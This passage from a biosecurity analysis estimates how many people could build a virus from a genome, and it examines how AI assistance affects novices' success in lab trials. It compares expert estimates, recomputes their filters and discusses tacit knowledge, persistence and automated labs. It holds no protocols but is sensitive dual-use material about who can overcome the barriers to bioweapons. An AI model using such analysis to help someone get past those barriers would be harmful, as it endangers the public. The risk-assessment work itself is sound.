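Sources differ in how certain they are about this number. The paper that says "perhaps 30,000" also refers, in its summary, to more than 1,000 people who could assemble a newly identified virus. Esvelt, interviewed in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, said "at least 30,000" people can assemble an influenza virus. Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* fairly calls the figure a "back-of-the-napkin estimate". The 30,000 figure depends on every virologist having the skill, a caveat that matters when it is cited as a minimum.

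### Two American estimates

Sharkey and Montague, whose figures Olvera reports, estimated how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. This meant considering laboratory access as well as skill, and both started with people who currently work or study in biology.

Sharkey assumes that 75% of his 100,000 faculty and doctoral students can do molecular cloning, a basic technique for copying and joining DNA, and that 20–30% have access to the cell culture equipment needed for a virus like influenza. He thinks only about a third would work out the reverse genetics approach for themselves from published procedures. Olvera gives 20,000–30,000 people after the first two filters and 6,000–10,000 after the third.

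The middle figure is 20–30% of all 100,000 people rather than of those left after the 75% filter, so it does not match the result of multiplying the filters in order.

| Step | As published | Each filter applied in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty and doctoral students | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 75% can do molecular cloning | – | 75,000 |
| 20–30% have the equipment | 20,000–30,000 | 15,000–22,500 |
| A third would work out the approach | 6,000–10,000 | 5,000–7,500 |
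| With the private sector (× 1.5 to 3) | 9,000–30,000 | 7,500–22,500 |

The published figure would be right if everyone who has the equipment can also do molecular cloning, because the first filter would then remove only people whom the second removes anyway. That is plausible, since someone who works in a cell culture laboratory has probably learned the basic techniques. The difference is only a quarter in either case.

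Montague estimates that 10% of his 400,000–700,000 people know how to perform boot-up, the final step in producing a live virus. He also estimates that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred has unsupervised access for long enough to run a project lasting hundreds of days. Multiplying the three fractions gives one in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people.

Olvera also reports Montague's estimate that 1,000 people in academia have access, before the boot-up filter. That is more than the 400 to 700 people the two access filters leave from the whole starting population, including industry. If 1,000 academics had access and one in ten of them had the boot-up skill, the count would be 100. The 1,000 may be a round number, and the discrepancy is minor compared with the others here.

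These are the published results and the main recalculations:

| Estimate | Starting population | Place | Filters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esvelt, 2021 | 2 million life science and bioengineering doctorates | World | 1/20 trained in cell culture, 1/20 of those skilled enough | 5,000 |
| Esvelt, 2022, first route | The same 2 million | World | 1/10, then 1/20 | 10,000 |
| Esvelt, 2022, second route | 30,000 virologists and similar scientists | World | None | 30,000 |
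| Sharkey, as published | 100,000 faculty and doctoral students | US | 75% cloning, 20–30% equipment, 1/3 work out the approach | 6,000–10,000 |
| Sharkey, filters in turn | The same 100,000 | US | The same | 5,000–7,500 |
| Sharkey, with industry | Academia, then × 1.5 to 3 | US | The same | 9,000–30,000 |
| Montague, as published | 400,000–700,000, including industry and technicians | US | 1/10 boot-up, 1/10 equipment, 1/100 unsupervised time | 40–70 |
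| Montague, maximum overlap | The same 400,000–700,000 | US | The same, but all passed by the same people | 4,000–7,000 |

The last row comes from a different assumption about how the filters overlap, explained below.

### Why Sharkey and Montague are a hundredfold apart

Replacing Sharkey's inputs with Montague's one at a time shows which ones matter. The calculation below uses midpoints of 25% for Sharkey's equipment filter and 550,000 for Montague's starting population. Sharkey's two skill filters, 75% and one-third, multiply to 25%.

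| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Sharkey's inputs | 6,250 |
| Start with 550,000 people instead of 100,000 | 34,375 |
| 10% have the skill instead of 25% | 13,750 |
| 10% have the equipment instead of 25% | 5,500 |
| 1% have long unsupervised access | 55 |

The first three changes nearly cancel out. Montague starts with a larger population but applies stricter filters for skill and equipment, so the two experts' estimates are only 12% apart before the last step. Nearly all of the gap between their final estimates comes from Montague's filter for unsupervised time, which Sharkey doesn't use.

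This helps explain one of the two disagreements Olvera describes, over whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. If colleagues would notice, one in a hundred is a reasonable guess, because only people with a laboratory largely to themselves have enough time, but many more people have effective access if colleagues wouldn't notice. A share of one in ten would raise Montague's figure to 400–700, and dropping the filter would raise it to 4,000–7,000.

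The other disagreement, about how difficult boot-up is, has a much smaller effect on the numbers. Sharkey's 25% and Montague's 10% also apply to different groups. Sharkey's 25,000 skilled academics would be less than 5% of Montague's 550,000 people, so Montague's 10% isn't obviously stricter. Montague may think boot-up is harder and still count more people who can do it, because he includes industry.

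The two equipment filters are hard to compare because Sharkey's 20–30% is a share of people, while Montague's one in ten is a share of laboratories. As an invented example, suppose that ten of 100 laboratories have the equipment and employ 30 people each, and the other 90 employ ten each. Only 10% of the laboratories have the equipment, but 300 of the 1,200 people, or 25%, work in an equipped laboratory. Larger laboratories probably tend to be better equipped, so the two experts could be describing the same situation.

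### Which filters measure skill

A count of people with the laboratory skill should leave out the access filters. Both of Esvelt's fractions concern skill, since they cover training and practice. Two of Sharkey's three filters also concern skill, but only one of Montague's does. The table below applies just the skill filters and covers only the United States.

| Estimate | Skill filters | Americans with the skill |
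|---|---|---|
| Esvelt, 2021 | 1/20 × 1/20 of about 274,000 doctorates | 700 |
| Esvelt, 2022, first route | 1/10 × 1/20 of the same | 1,400 |
| Esvelt, 2022, second route | None | 10,000 |
| Sharkey, academia | 75% × 1/3 of 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Sharkey, with industry | The same, × 1.5 to 3 | 37,500–75,000 |
| Montague | 1/10 of 400,000–700,000 | 40,000–70,000 |

Ranking the experts by the number of skilled people their inputs imply almost reverses the order of their published figures. Montague's published figure is by far the lowest of the three, yet his inputs imply one of the largest numbers of skilled people. His range is nearly the same as Sharkey's with industry included. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, because Sharkey's multiplier for the private sector is a guess and may already allow for differences in equipment. But their estimates of the number of skilled people clearly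 don't differ a hundredfold.

Esvelt's first route gives much lower figures partly because he chose cautious fractions and partly because he counted only people with doctorates. Sharkey's starting population is mostly doctoral students, and Montague's includes technicians. Esvelt's count is broader in one respect, because it includes people with doctorates whatever they do now. Both American estimates would omit a virologist who now works in a bank. Starting with current laboratory staff and students is itself a kind of access filter, so removing the later filters does not add back people who have left the laboratory.

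Olvera also doesn't mention postdocs when describing Sharkey's starting population. If Sharkey did leave them out, the omission is serious, because many postdocs do laboratory work full time. One synthetic biologist whom Righetti interviewed said that undergraduates learn the relevant knowledge but that carrying out the experiments takes the independence of a postdoc. On that view, most of Sharkey's 60,000 doctoral students would not count. Removing all of them reduces his 25,000 skilled academics to 10,000, before adding postdocs.

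How the experts treat access depends on whose laboratory they think an attacker would use. Sharkey and Montague consider the equipment people have at work. Esvelt applies no access filter because he thinks almost anyone with the skill earns enough to pay for the materials. Righetti's wealth filter assumes that attackers buy their own equipment. Righetti considered that some biologists could use an employer's laboratory instead, but decided after talking to biosecurity experts that this factor was too small to include.

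Righetti's access filter keeps 60% of people with laboratory biology PhDs, while Montague's two access filters together keep one person in a thousand, a 600-fold difference. Both approaches could be reasonable for their own questions, but an analyst who applied both would remove people for lacking an employer's laboratory and then remove more for being unable to afford a replacement.

### The case for a small skill share

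In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera explains why practitioners think few people can do this work. Like Endy, the practitioners describe laboratory work as an apprenticeship. Even learning to handle small volumes of liquid correctly can take a student more than fifty attempts, and a beginner may ruin a sample without knowing why.

A reader who has worked with DNA commented under the article that this was "a slight exaggeration", because basic coordination and first-year laboratory training are enough for most of the tasks described. Esvelt goes further, arguing that scientists publish detailed procedures partly to make tacit knowledge unnecessary. He cites a study which found that a typical advance in biotechnology took one year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and other people with moderate skills, and 12–13 years to reach high school students.

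If that pattern holds for producing viruses, the skill share rises over time, and every filter should carry the date of its estimate. Esvelt's one in twenty from 2021 would already be too low. But a pattern typical of biotechnology may not hold for one difficult technique. Righetti cites a 2023 report in which most of the experts consulted expected boot-up to remain challenging and to require experience with the particular virus. But the National Academies concluded in a 2018 report that one person with fairly common laboratory skills could produce most simpler viruses.

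The tacit knowledge argument applies most strongly to people who have never worked in a laboratory, and none of these estimates starts with them. Sharkey's faculty and doctoral students already know how to handle liquids, but many lack experience with viruses. Neither the fifty attempts nor the reader's reply shows how many have that experience. So the argument is a good reason to use a skill share well below 100%, but it is too imprecise to settle whether the share should be 10% or 25%.

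### When several filters remove the same people

Multiplying filters gives the right count only if each filter removes the same fraction of the people who passed the others as of everyone. For Montague's three filters, suppose that of a country's 10,000 researchers, 1,000 have the skill, 1,000 work in an equipped laboratory and 100 have long unsupervised access. If passing one filter makes a person no more or less likely to pass the others, 100 people have both the skill and the equipment, and only one of them also has the access.

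Now suppose that all 100 people with unsupervised access also work in equipped laboratories and have the skill. Then 100 people meet all three requirements, a hundred times as many, although each filter is unchanged. With Montague's starting population, the result is 4,000–7,000 people instead of 40–70.

The 4,000–7,000 is close to Sharkey's 6,000–10,000, but it is an upper bound on what Montague's answer should have been. Only one person in a hundred has the unsupervised access, so no more than one in a hundred can meet all three requirements. The lower bound is zero, because there may be nobody with that access who also has the skill. Montague's 40–70 is the result if the three requirements are unrelated.

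Skill and equipment tend to go together, but it is less clear whether unsupervised access goes with either. Senior scientists may have the most freedom, but some haven't done an experiment in years, while doctoral students with recent practice often share a busy laboratory. This could raise or lower the estimate.

We can calculate the effect of partial overlap by estimating what fraction of the people who pass each filter also pass the next. The fractions below are invented, except in the first row. In every row, we assume that 10% of Montague's 400,000–700,000 people have the skill.

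| Skilled people who have the equipment | Of those, people with unsupervised access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 40–70 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 200–350 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1,000–1,750 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 4,000–7,000 |

The second row makes the modest assumption that half of the people who can perform boot-up are employed somewhere equipped for it, and the result is five times the published figure. The true figure under Montague's inputs is therefore more likely to be in the hundreds than in the tens, but there is no data on how much the groups overlap.

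Esvelt's 2021 calculation avoids this problem because his second fraction applies only to people who already have the cell culture training. Multiplying the fractions is therefore correct whether or not training and skill are correlated, though the fractions themselves may still be wrong. Questions to experts about such a filter can take the same form, such as what share of skilled people in equipped laboratories could work alone for months, rather than what share of all biologists could.

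Analysts make a similar error when they estimate one person's chance of completing a long procedure by treating its steps as unrelated. Righetti points out that this makes the estimate too low, because a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably a good one and more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh. In an invented example, half the people in a group have a 99% chance of completing each step and the other half have a 50% chance, for an average of about 75%. Multiplying that average over fourteen steps gives a success rate of about 2%. The true rate is 43%, because nearly nine in ten of the more able half succeed and almost nobody else does.

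Splitting a task into more requirements makes this worse. Adding a fourth filter of one in ten to Montague's calculation would reduce his answer to between four and seven people in the United States, and a fifth such filter would reduce it to less than one, even though each filter might sound reasonable by itself. Righetti calls this danger the "multiple-stage fallacy" when estimating how many people who succeed in the laboratory would still fail at the practical obstacles. People who have got that far are more capable than average, so their estimated chance of passing the next stage has to be higher than it would be for everyone.

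### Data and judgement

In all of these estimates the starting population comes largely from data, and the filters come almost entirely from judgement.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Esvelt: 2 million doctorates | OECD records |
| Esvelt: 1/20 or 1/10 trained, 1/20 skilled | Judgement |
| Esvelt: 2,500 US virology doctorates | Survey of Earned Doctorates |
| Esvelt: × 4 for related fields | Judgement |
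| Esvelt: × 3 for the world | OECD graduate data, which don't separate virology, so partly judgement |
| Sharkey: 100,000 academics and students | Bureau of Labor Statistics and National Science Foundation |
| Sharkey: 75%, 20–30%, 1/3, and × 1.5 to 3 | Judgement |
| Montague: 400,000–700,000 people | No source given, but close to the job statistics |
| Montague: 1/10, 1/10 and 1/100 | Judgement |

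These estimates depend mostly on judgement, which reduces Esvelt's two million people 400-fold in the 2021 version, Sharkey's 100,000 people 10- to 17-fold and Montague's population 10,000-fold. A 20% error in the OECD records would change Esvelt's answer by 20%, while his revision of a single fraction doubled it.

All three acknowledge this. Esvelt introduces his fractions with the word "assuming", and Olvera describes the American estimates as back-of-the-envelope. Montague begins the abstract of his 2023 paper by noting that there are no empirical data on what an attacker could do with modern biotechnology, which is why he built a theoretical model. But people can easily quote a figure such as 30,000 without its assumptions, and it then looks as reliable as the degree counts it started from.

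Surveys and entry records could replace some of the judgements with data fairly cheaply. A survey of new doctoral graduates could ask whether they had learned cell culture. A survey of laboratories could record their equipment and how many people use it, which would also show how often the two go together. Universities with electronic door locks could use entry records to work out how many people regularly work alone. Investigators in the anthrax case used such records to see who had been in a laboratory. The skill filters are harder to replace, because people can be wrong about their own ability and the only way to check is to watch them do comparable, harmless work.

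## How well credentials predict success at the bench

In the summer of 2025, researchers watched 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spend eight weeks on harmless versions of the relevant work. Their completion rate is the closest thing to a measurement of what share of people have the necessary skills, but it covers only beginners. For people with doctorates, and for most graduates, analysts still rely on expert opinion.

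### What experts believe

Righetti found only one earlier estimate that put explicit numbers on the chance of success in the laboratory. It came from a 2024 report by Sophie Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, which drew on twelve experts. The report put the chance at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. Righetti applies the first range to people with STEM bachelor's degrees and the second to people with laboratory biology PhDs. The second range is generous for that group, since many of them have never worked with a virus.

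The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). It asked how long would-be attackers would keep trying and how likely they were to succeed after a given number of months. Together, the median answers imply that about 11% of people with PhDs and 1% of people with STEM bachelor's degrees would succeed. Individual answers spanned several orders of magnitude.

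As a rough check, Righetti also applied error rates from other skilled work, such as surgery, to the steps of a laboratory procedure.

| Source | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM bachelors |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' twelve experts | 55–75% (highly skilled people) | 0–5% (novices) |
| Forecasting survey | 11% | 1% |
| Error rates in other skilled work | 13% | 0.02% |
| Righetti's choice | 20% (range 5–50%) | 1% (range 0.1–4%) |

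Righetti's summary gives a skill share of 0.1% for everyone else, but the chapter that derives it gives 0.05%. The lower figure would cut the number of capable people in this group from 200,000 to 100,000, and the total for all three groups from 430,000 to 330,000.

### How persistence changes the figures

The survey's median respondent thought that a STEM bachelor who kept trying would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The combined figure for STEM bachelors is only 1% because most attackers would give up long before a year had passed.

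Righetti estimates that of the people who put in at least one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The share still trying is therefore roughly one divided by the number of months. Multiplying the share of people who stop at each stage by their chance of success gives the overall rate:

| Time before giving up | Share of people | Chance of success | Contribution |
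|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | Close to 0 | 0 |
| 3–6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6–12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Everyone | 100% | | 0.97% |

The 8% who last a year account for 58% of the successes in this simplified version and 63% in Righetti's calculation. The survey respondents expected people to give up sooner than Righetti expects, with only 5% lasting a year, but their figures still give about 0.9%.

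Persistence could also explain much of the gap between the estimates of 11% and 55–75% for the most skilled group. If 65% of PhDs would succeed given six months, and only 16% of attackers would try for that long, about 10% would succeed overall. Rose's experts may have assumed people had as much time as they needed, in which case the two panels hardly disagree.

The evidence on persistence is thin. Righetti used a collection of past terrorist and criminal cases, mostly bomb plots, in which 5% to 45% of the perpetrators seem to have spent at least a year preparing. If the true figure were 45%, those people alone would raise the share for STEM bachelors to about 3%. Righetti also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, but only as a sanity check. The model applies the same persistence rate to all three groups, which is doubtful for people who have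 already spent five or more years on a doctorate.

An analyst who only wants to know how many people have the skill should leave out persistence, because it describes how attackers behave, much as intent does. But the analyst then has to state how much time people get. On the survey's figures, 20 million STEM bachelors would include 160,000 people who could succeed within three months and 1.4 million who could succeed within a year. Most of the 1.4 million would first have to learn the skill.

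### Tests on paper

Many studies of AI and biology test people with written questions, which are cheaper and safer than laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with internet access correctly answered about 5% of difficult biology questions, while novices who also had AI models correctly answered more than 17%. On one set of virology questions, the average score was 5% without AI models and 28% with them.

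These results show that AI can give beginners answers they could not find by themselves. They are little help in estimating the skill share, because the study did not test laboratory work. AI models already do extremely well on such tests without a human. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If written scores directly predicted laboratory success, a beginner with that model should have done very well at the bench in 2025.

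### Watching beginners at the bench

The non-profit Active Site tested this in a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which Righetti co-authored, describes the trial. Earlier hands-on studies of AI assistance were short or had ten participants or fewer.

No participant could have more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, 22 of the 153 had a bachelor's or master's degree, and nobody reported a doctorate. According to the paper, half studied a biological subject and another third a different STEM subject, 82% in total, though the STEM share is 88% in one of its tables.

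Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters.

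| Task | Without AI (76 people) | With AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| **All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus)** | **5 (6.6%)** | **4 (5.2%)** |

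(Some of the counts come from working backwards from the published differences and ratios.)

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Only five people without AI succeeded, so the true completion rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Dropouts made little difference to the rate, which was 7.8% among the 64 people in that group who attended nearly every session.

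The trial also tested the forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
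| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best, but their forecast for beginners without AI was more than four times too high. The groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant, so this could be partly luck. It still calls for caution about skill shares based on expert opinion. The experts who supplied Righetti's figures may have overestimated beginners too, though they were judging a different task.

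### Why 6.6% is not the skill share

Multiplying 6.6% by Righetti's 20 million STEM bachelor's degree holders to get 1.3 million capable people would be a mistake, mainly because the trial's tasks were much easier than the work Righetti has in mind. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the steps, and tested each task separately, so participants never had to carry one piece of work through from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

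Other features of the trial made success harder. Participants had at most 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. They could not study at home, email an expert or post a question on a forum, whereas an attacker could at least study at home. Most had not finished a degree, so they would count as "everyone else" rather than among Righetti's graduates, and Righetti's skill share for "everyone else" is 0.1% or less.

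The trial's result and Righetti's estimates could both be right. If one in seven of the people who can complete the trial's tasks could do the full work, 6.6% would become 0.9%, close to the 1% for STEM bachelors. For Righetti's 0.1% to apply to the participants, only one in 66 of those who can complete the tasks could do the full work. That seems low for people who have just taught themselves three laboratory techniques in eight weeks. But the participants were not typical of people without a degree, because most were science students who had volunteered to spend two months in a laboratory.

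METR values the trial partly because it provides a baseline for novices, which experts had disagreed about. The baseline should also stay useful longer than the comparison with AI, which tested models that are now well over a year old. METR recommends running such trials about every six months, and this one cost $1.9 million.

### Who succeeded

Hong and colleagues tested whether participants with more biology experience did better, as they should if credentials predict success because they reflect experience. They found no relationship between previous experience, which they scored from 0 to 30, and success at growing cells, the only core task that enough people completed for this test. The best estimate was that one standard deviation more experience raised the odds of success by 2%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 28% fall to a 43% rise.

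This doesn't mean that training is useless, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice, and 84% of participants scored 10 or lower on the scale. Comparing novices with one another reveals little about the effect of five years of doctoral research. The trial does suggest that an introductory laboratory course, which is all that many science graduates have had, may give them only a slight advantage. The published comparisons don't cover degree or field of study, so they don't show whether the biology students did better than the programmers.

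A test of non-verbal reasoning, in which people complete visual patterns, did predict success. Scoring one standard deviation higher nearly doubled the odds, which would raise a 50% chance to about 66%. Participants took the test at the end, so the scores come mostly from those who stayed. Their average was about 115, one standard deviation above that of the general population, which is another reason to expect a lower completion rate in that population.

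People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. Across both groups, nine of the 23 people who produced the virus (39%) also joined the DNA correctly, compared with 17 of the other 130 (13%). Leaving out people who missed many sessions narrows the gap only slightly, to 41% versus 16%.

This is evidence that the filters overlap. Multiplying the separate success rates without AI (55%, 18% and 12%) gives a prediction that 1.2% of people would complete all three core tasks, but the actual figure was more than five times higher. Part of the overlap comes from the study design, since people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but joining the DNA did not depend on either task.

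### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Experts disagree about what share of credentialed people have the necessary skills largely because they disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, concludes that papers and protocols record only a small part of what makes an experiment work, and that people who learn the rest from a colleague must still adapt it to their own laboratory. Righetti cites James Revill and Catherine Jefferson in support of the same view. They reported in 2014 that learning to handle a pipette properly can take weeks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make a working biological weapon also supports this view.

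Esvelt and the National Academies consider the barrier much lower. Righetti adds that much of the evidence for tacit knowledge dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, suppliers have started selling kits for some difficult steps, and scientists have posted videos of procedures that people once had to learn in person.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a piece for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty:

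| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom are a real barrier for beginners, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only those near the top. As evidence that basic skills are easy to acquire, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022. Using that argument to estimate what share of graduates have the skills would be circular, because it assumes that people with a biology degree have them. The examples they give of school students and amateurs who have engineered bacteria are more persuasive, though those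 people chose to do it and many had mentors.

The Active Site trial supports Jia and colleagues on manual techniques. Without AI or a teacher, half of the participants met the standard for measuring liquids within about three days, typically after eight submissions. Each submission involved a series of measurements, so this may not conflict with the fifty attempts that Olvera's practitioners described. In addition, 55% of participants grew cells, a task that many people expected to require an experienced eye. Hong and colleagues call this result much higher than they had anticipated, although their planning figures assumed 53%.

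The tasks that almost everyone failed are harder to interpret. Participants may have lacked the manual skill, as the tacit knowledge argument predicts, or they may have had the wrong plan. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the notebooks and AI conversations to find out which. They looked at the DNA task in the group with AI, where 60 people had got as far as requesting materials.

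Rodriguez and colleagues found that 31 of the 60 people had the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt, so they could not have succeeded however skilful they were. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so 44 seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several options and, according to the notebooks, then used the wrong one.

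If the other 31 had used a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who plan well may also be better at the bench. Still, about half of those who started the task failed for a reason that more accurate written advice could fix. Rodriguez and colleagues blame incorrect AI advice for much of this and report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

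For basic techniques, the evidence now favours the view that tacit knowledge is a modest barrier. That evidence bears much less on the harder skills that Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind, because Active Site chose tasks with established procedures and provided working equipment, so participants rarely had to solve an undocumented problem. The main disagreement is still over how much of the real work requires that kind of judgement, and a trial with harmless tasks could only partly resolve it.

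### How skills fade

Everyone in the trial was learning for the first time, but most people in a headcount learned years ago. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge decays without practice, while written knowledge lasts much longer. Someone who left the laboratory ten years ago may therefore remember why a procedure works but still ruin the first few samples.

Under Righetti's range of 0.5% to 5% skill loss a year for PhDs, someone who graduated twenty years ago counts as 36% to 90% of a new graduate. The rate is an average over people who have worked in a laboratory ever since and people who left right after their PhD. A constant rate fits neither group well, because those who stayed may have improved and those who left probably lost skill fastest in the first few years.

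As an example with an invented split and shares, suppose that half of 1,000 PhDs still do laboratory work and have a skill share of 35%, while the other half have left and have a share of 5%. The average is 20%, the same as Righetti's figure. An analyst who applied 20% to each group would count 100 capable people among the 500 who stayed, when there are really 175, and 100 among the 500 who left, when there are really 25. The skill share therefore has to match the group being counted, and one meant for everyone with a degree is too low for people currently employed at the bench.

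The effect of faded skills also depends on how fast people relearn them. If Jia and colleagues are right that beginners can learn manual techniques within weeks, former scientists should need no longer, and forgotten hand skills would barely reduce the number of people who could do the work within a year. Judgement takes longer to build, and nobody seems to have measured how fast biologists lose it. A trial could measure this by giving the same harmless tasks to current researchers and to people who left the laboratory five, ten and twenty years ago.

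### What a degree predicts

A laboratory doctorate is good evidence that someone has spent years doing experiments and kept going when many of them failed. It is reasonable to expect PhDs to have a large advantage over other graduates, and many responses to the forecasting survey implied that they were more than ten times as likely to succeed, especially when they had less than six months. But nobody has measured this advantage in a trial like Active Site's.

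In Righetti's figures, PhDs are twenty times as likely to succeed as STEM bachelors (20% against 1%). The ratio can't be that large on the trial's easier tasks, because beginners succeeded 6.6% of the time and twenty times that is more than 100%. One alternative is to compare odds. Righetti's figures correspond to odds of 1 to 4 for PhDs and 1 to 99 for bachelors, a ratio of about 25. Applying that ratio to the beginners' 6.6% predicts that about 64% of PhDs would complete the three core tasks. If Active Site tested PhDs and only 30% succeeded, Righetti's gap would look too wide.

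A STEM bachelor's degree is a much weaker guide than a PhD, since programmers have one as well as biologists. In the trial, reasoning ability predicted success better than modest differences in experience. Neither degree shows who would persist, and persistence makes a large difference to the estimates for beginners. Righetti's range for STEM bachelors, 0.1% to 4%, spans a factor of 40, compared with only ten for PhDs.

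AI could further weaken the link between credentials and success by providing some of what people now learn during a doctorate. In Righetti's AI coaching scenario, the share of people with the needed skill rises from 20% to 40% among PhDs and from 1% to 11% among those with a STEM bachelor's degree. PhDs would then be less than four times as likely to succeed as bachelor's graduates, down from twenty times.

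An AI system would have to speed up learning greatly to have that effect. Even if it guaranteed success to every STEM graduate who kept trying for a year, the overall share would rise only to about 8%, because so few would last that long. To reach 11%, it would also have to help many people who give up within a year. The trial found some signs of faster learning. People with AI grew cells about six days sooner and reached nearly every intermediate step more often, but they did not complete the full set of tasks more often.

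Laboratory automation could also weaken the link between credentials and success at the bench by doing the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request needs much less bench skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and did not test whether a beginner could do anything dangerous. If such laboratories become common, analysts will have to count the people who can get access to one as well as those who could do the work by hand.

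## Capable people the statistics miss

The size of the formula's last term, *capable people outside the headcount*, depends on whom the headcount already includes. Esvelt's 2021 count started from people with doctorates, so he suggested roughly doubling it to allow for technicians and students. Righetti's third group includes everyone without a relevant degree, at a skill share of 0.1%, so it already covers an amateur who learned biology from videos, and adding amateurs to the total would count them twice. Often a count does include capable people but puts them in a group whose skill share is too low for them.

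### Students and people who left early

Doctoral students are the easiest group to add, because universities report how many they enrol. Righetti's two broad laboratory fields produce 27% of American doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences, so they probably contain about 16,000 of Sharkey's 60,000 students. If the most advanced third are as likely to have the skill as people with PhDs, and the rest don't have it yet, Righetti's rate of 20% gives about 1,100 capable students. They would add 13% to the 8,300 capable American PhDs that Righetti's inputs imply.

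People who quit a doctorate are harder to find. Nearly all of them have a bachelor's degree, so they fall into Righetti's middle group, of whom 1% are counted as capable. If a quarter of doctoral students quit (an assumed figure), there is one leaver for every three graduates, or about 25,000 Americans of working age alongside the 76,000 who finished in the two fields. Some leavers spent four years in a laboratory and may be nearly as skilled as graduates, but those who left after a year may have learned little. If 10% of the leavers could do the work (also assumed), that would be 2,500 people, but applying the middle group's 1% gives only 250.

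There are far more undergraduates. American universities awarded 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, which implies more than 500,000 biology students at any time. At Righetti's rate of 0.1%, about 530 of them would be capable. At the 1% rate for people who have finished a degree, about 5,300 would be. The 6.6% completion rate in the Active Site trial is consistent with either rate, because the trial's tasks were much easier than the full work.

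### Amateurs and community laboratories

Community laboratories are shared workspaces where members of the public can do biology, usually for a fee. They keep track of their members, so an analyst could ask them for numbers. But a membership list may include both people who took one evening class and people who come every week, and it probably includes graduates and working scientists whom a degree count already covers.

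Even without a membership total for community laboratories, we can calculate how many members they would need to affect the estimates. Raising Righetti's worldwide total of 430,000 capable people by 1% would take 4,300 capable members. If 1% of members had the skill, the same share as among STEM graduates, that would require 430,000 members, or 4,300 laboratories with 100 members each, which is surely many more than exist. Community laboratories could make slightly more difference to a narrower count. If they had 10,000 members and the same 1% were capable, they would add 100 people, or 2%, to the 5,000 doctorate holders in Esvelt's 2021 estimate.

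The skill share could be higher than 1%, because people who do laboratory work as a hobby are probably persistent, and persistent people account for most of the successes in Righetti's model. A useful survey would ask members how many hours they spend at the bench, which procedures they have completed and what degrees they hold. The question about degrees matters most, because it lets the analyst remove people already counted.

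Self-taught people who work at home don't appear on any list, so any estimate of their number would be a guess. The Active Site trial is a poor guide to this group, because its participants had a fully equipped laboratory.

### Countries with poor or late statistics

Righetti and Esvelt's second route reaches a world total by multiplying American figures, so the total includes even countries that publish no figures. An analyst who adds up national figures has to deal with missing and outdated ones. If a country's graduating classes have long grown by 10% a year, a five-year-old figure is 38% too low, and so is the stock of graduates calculated from it.

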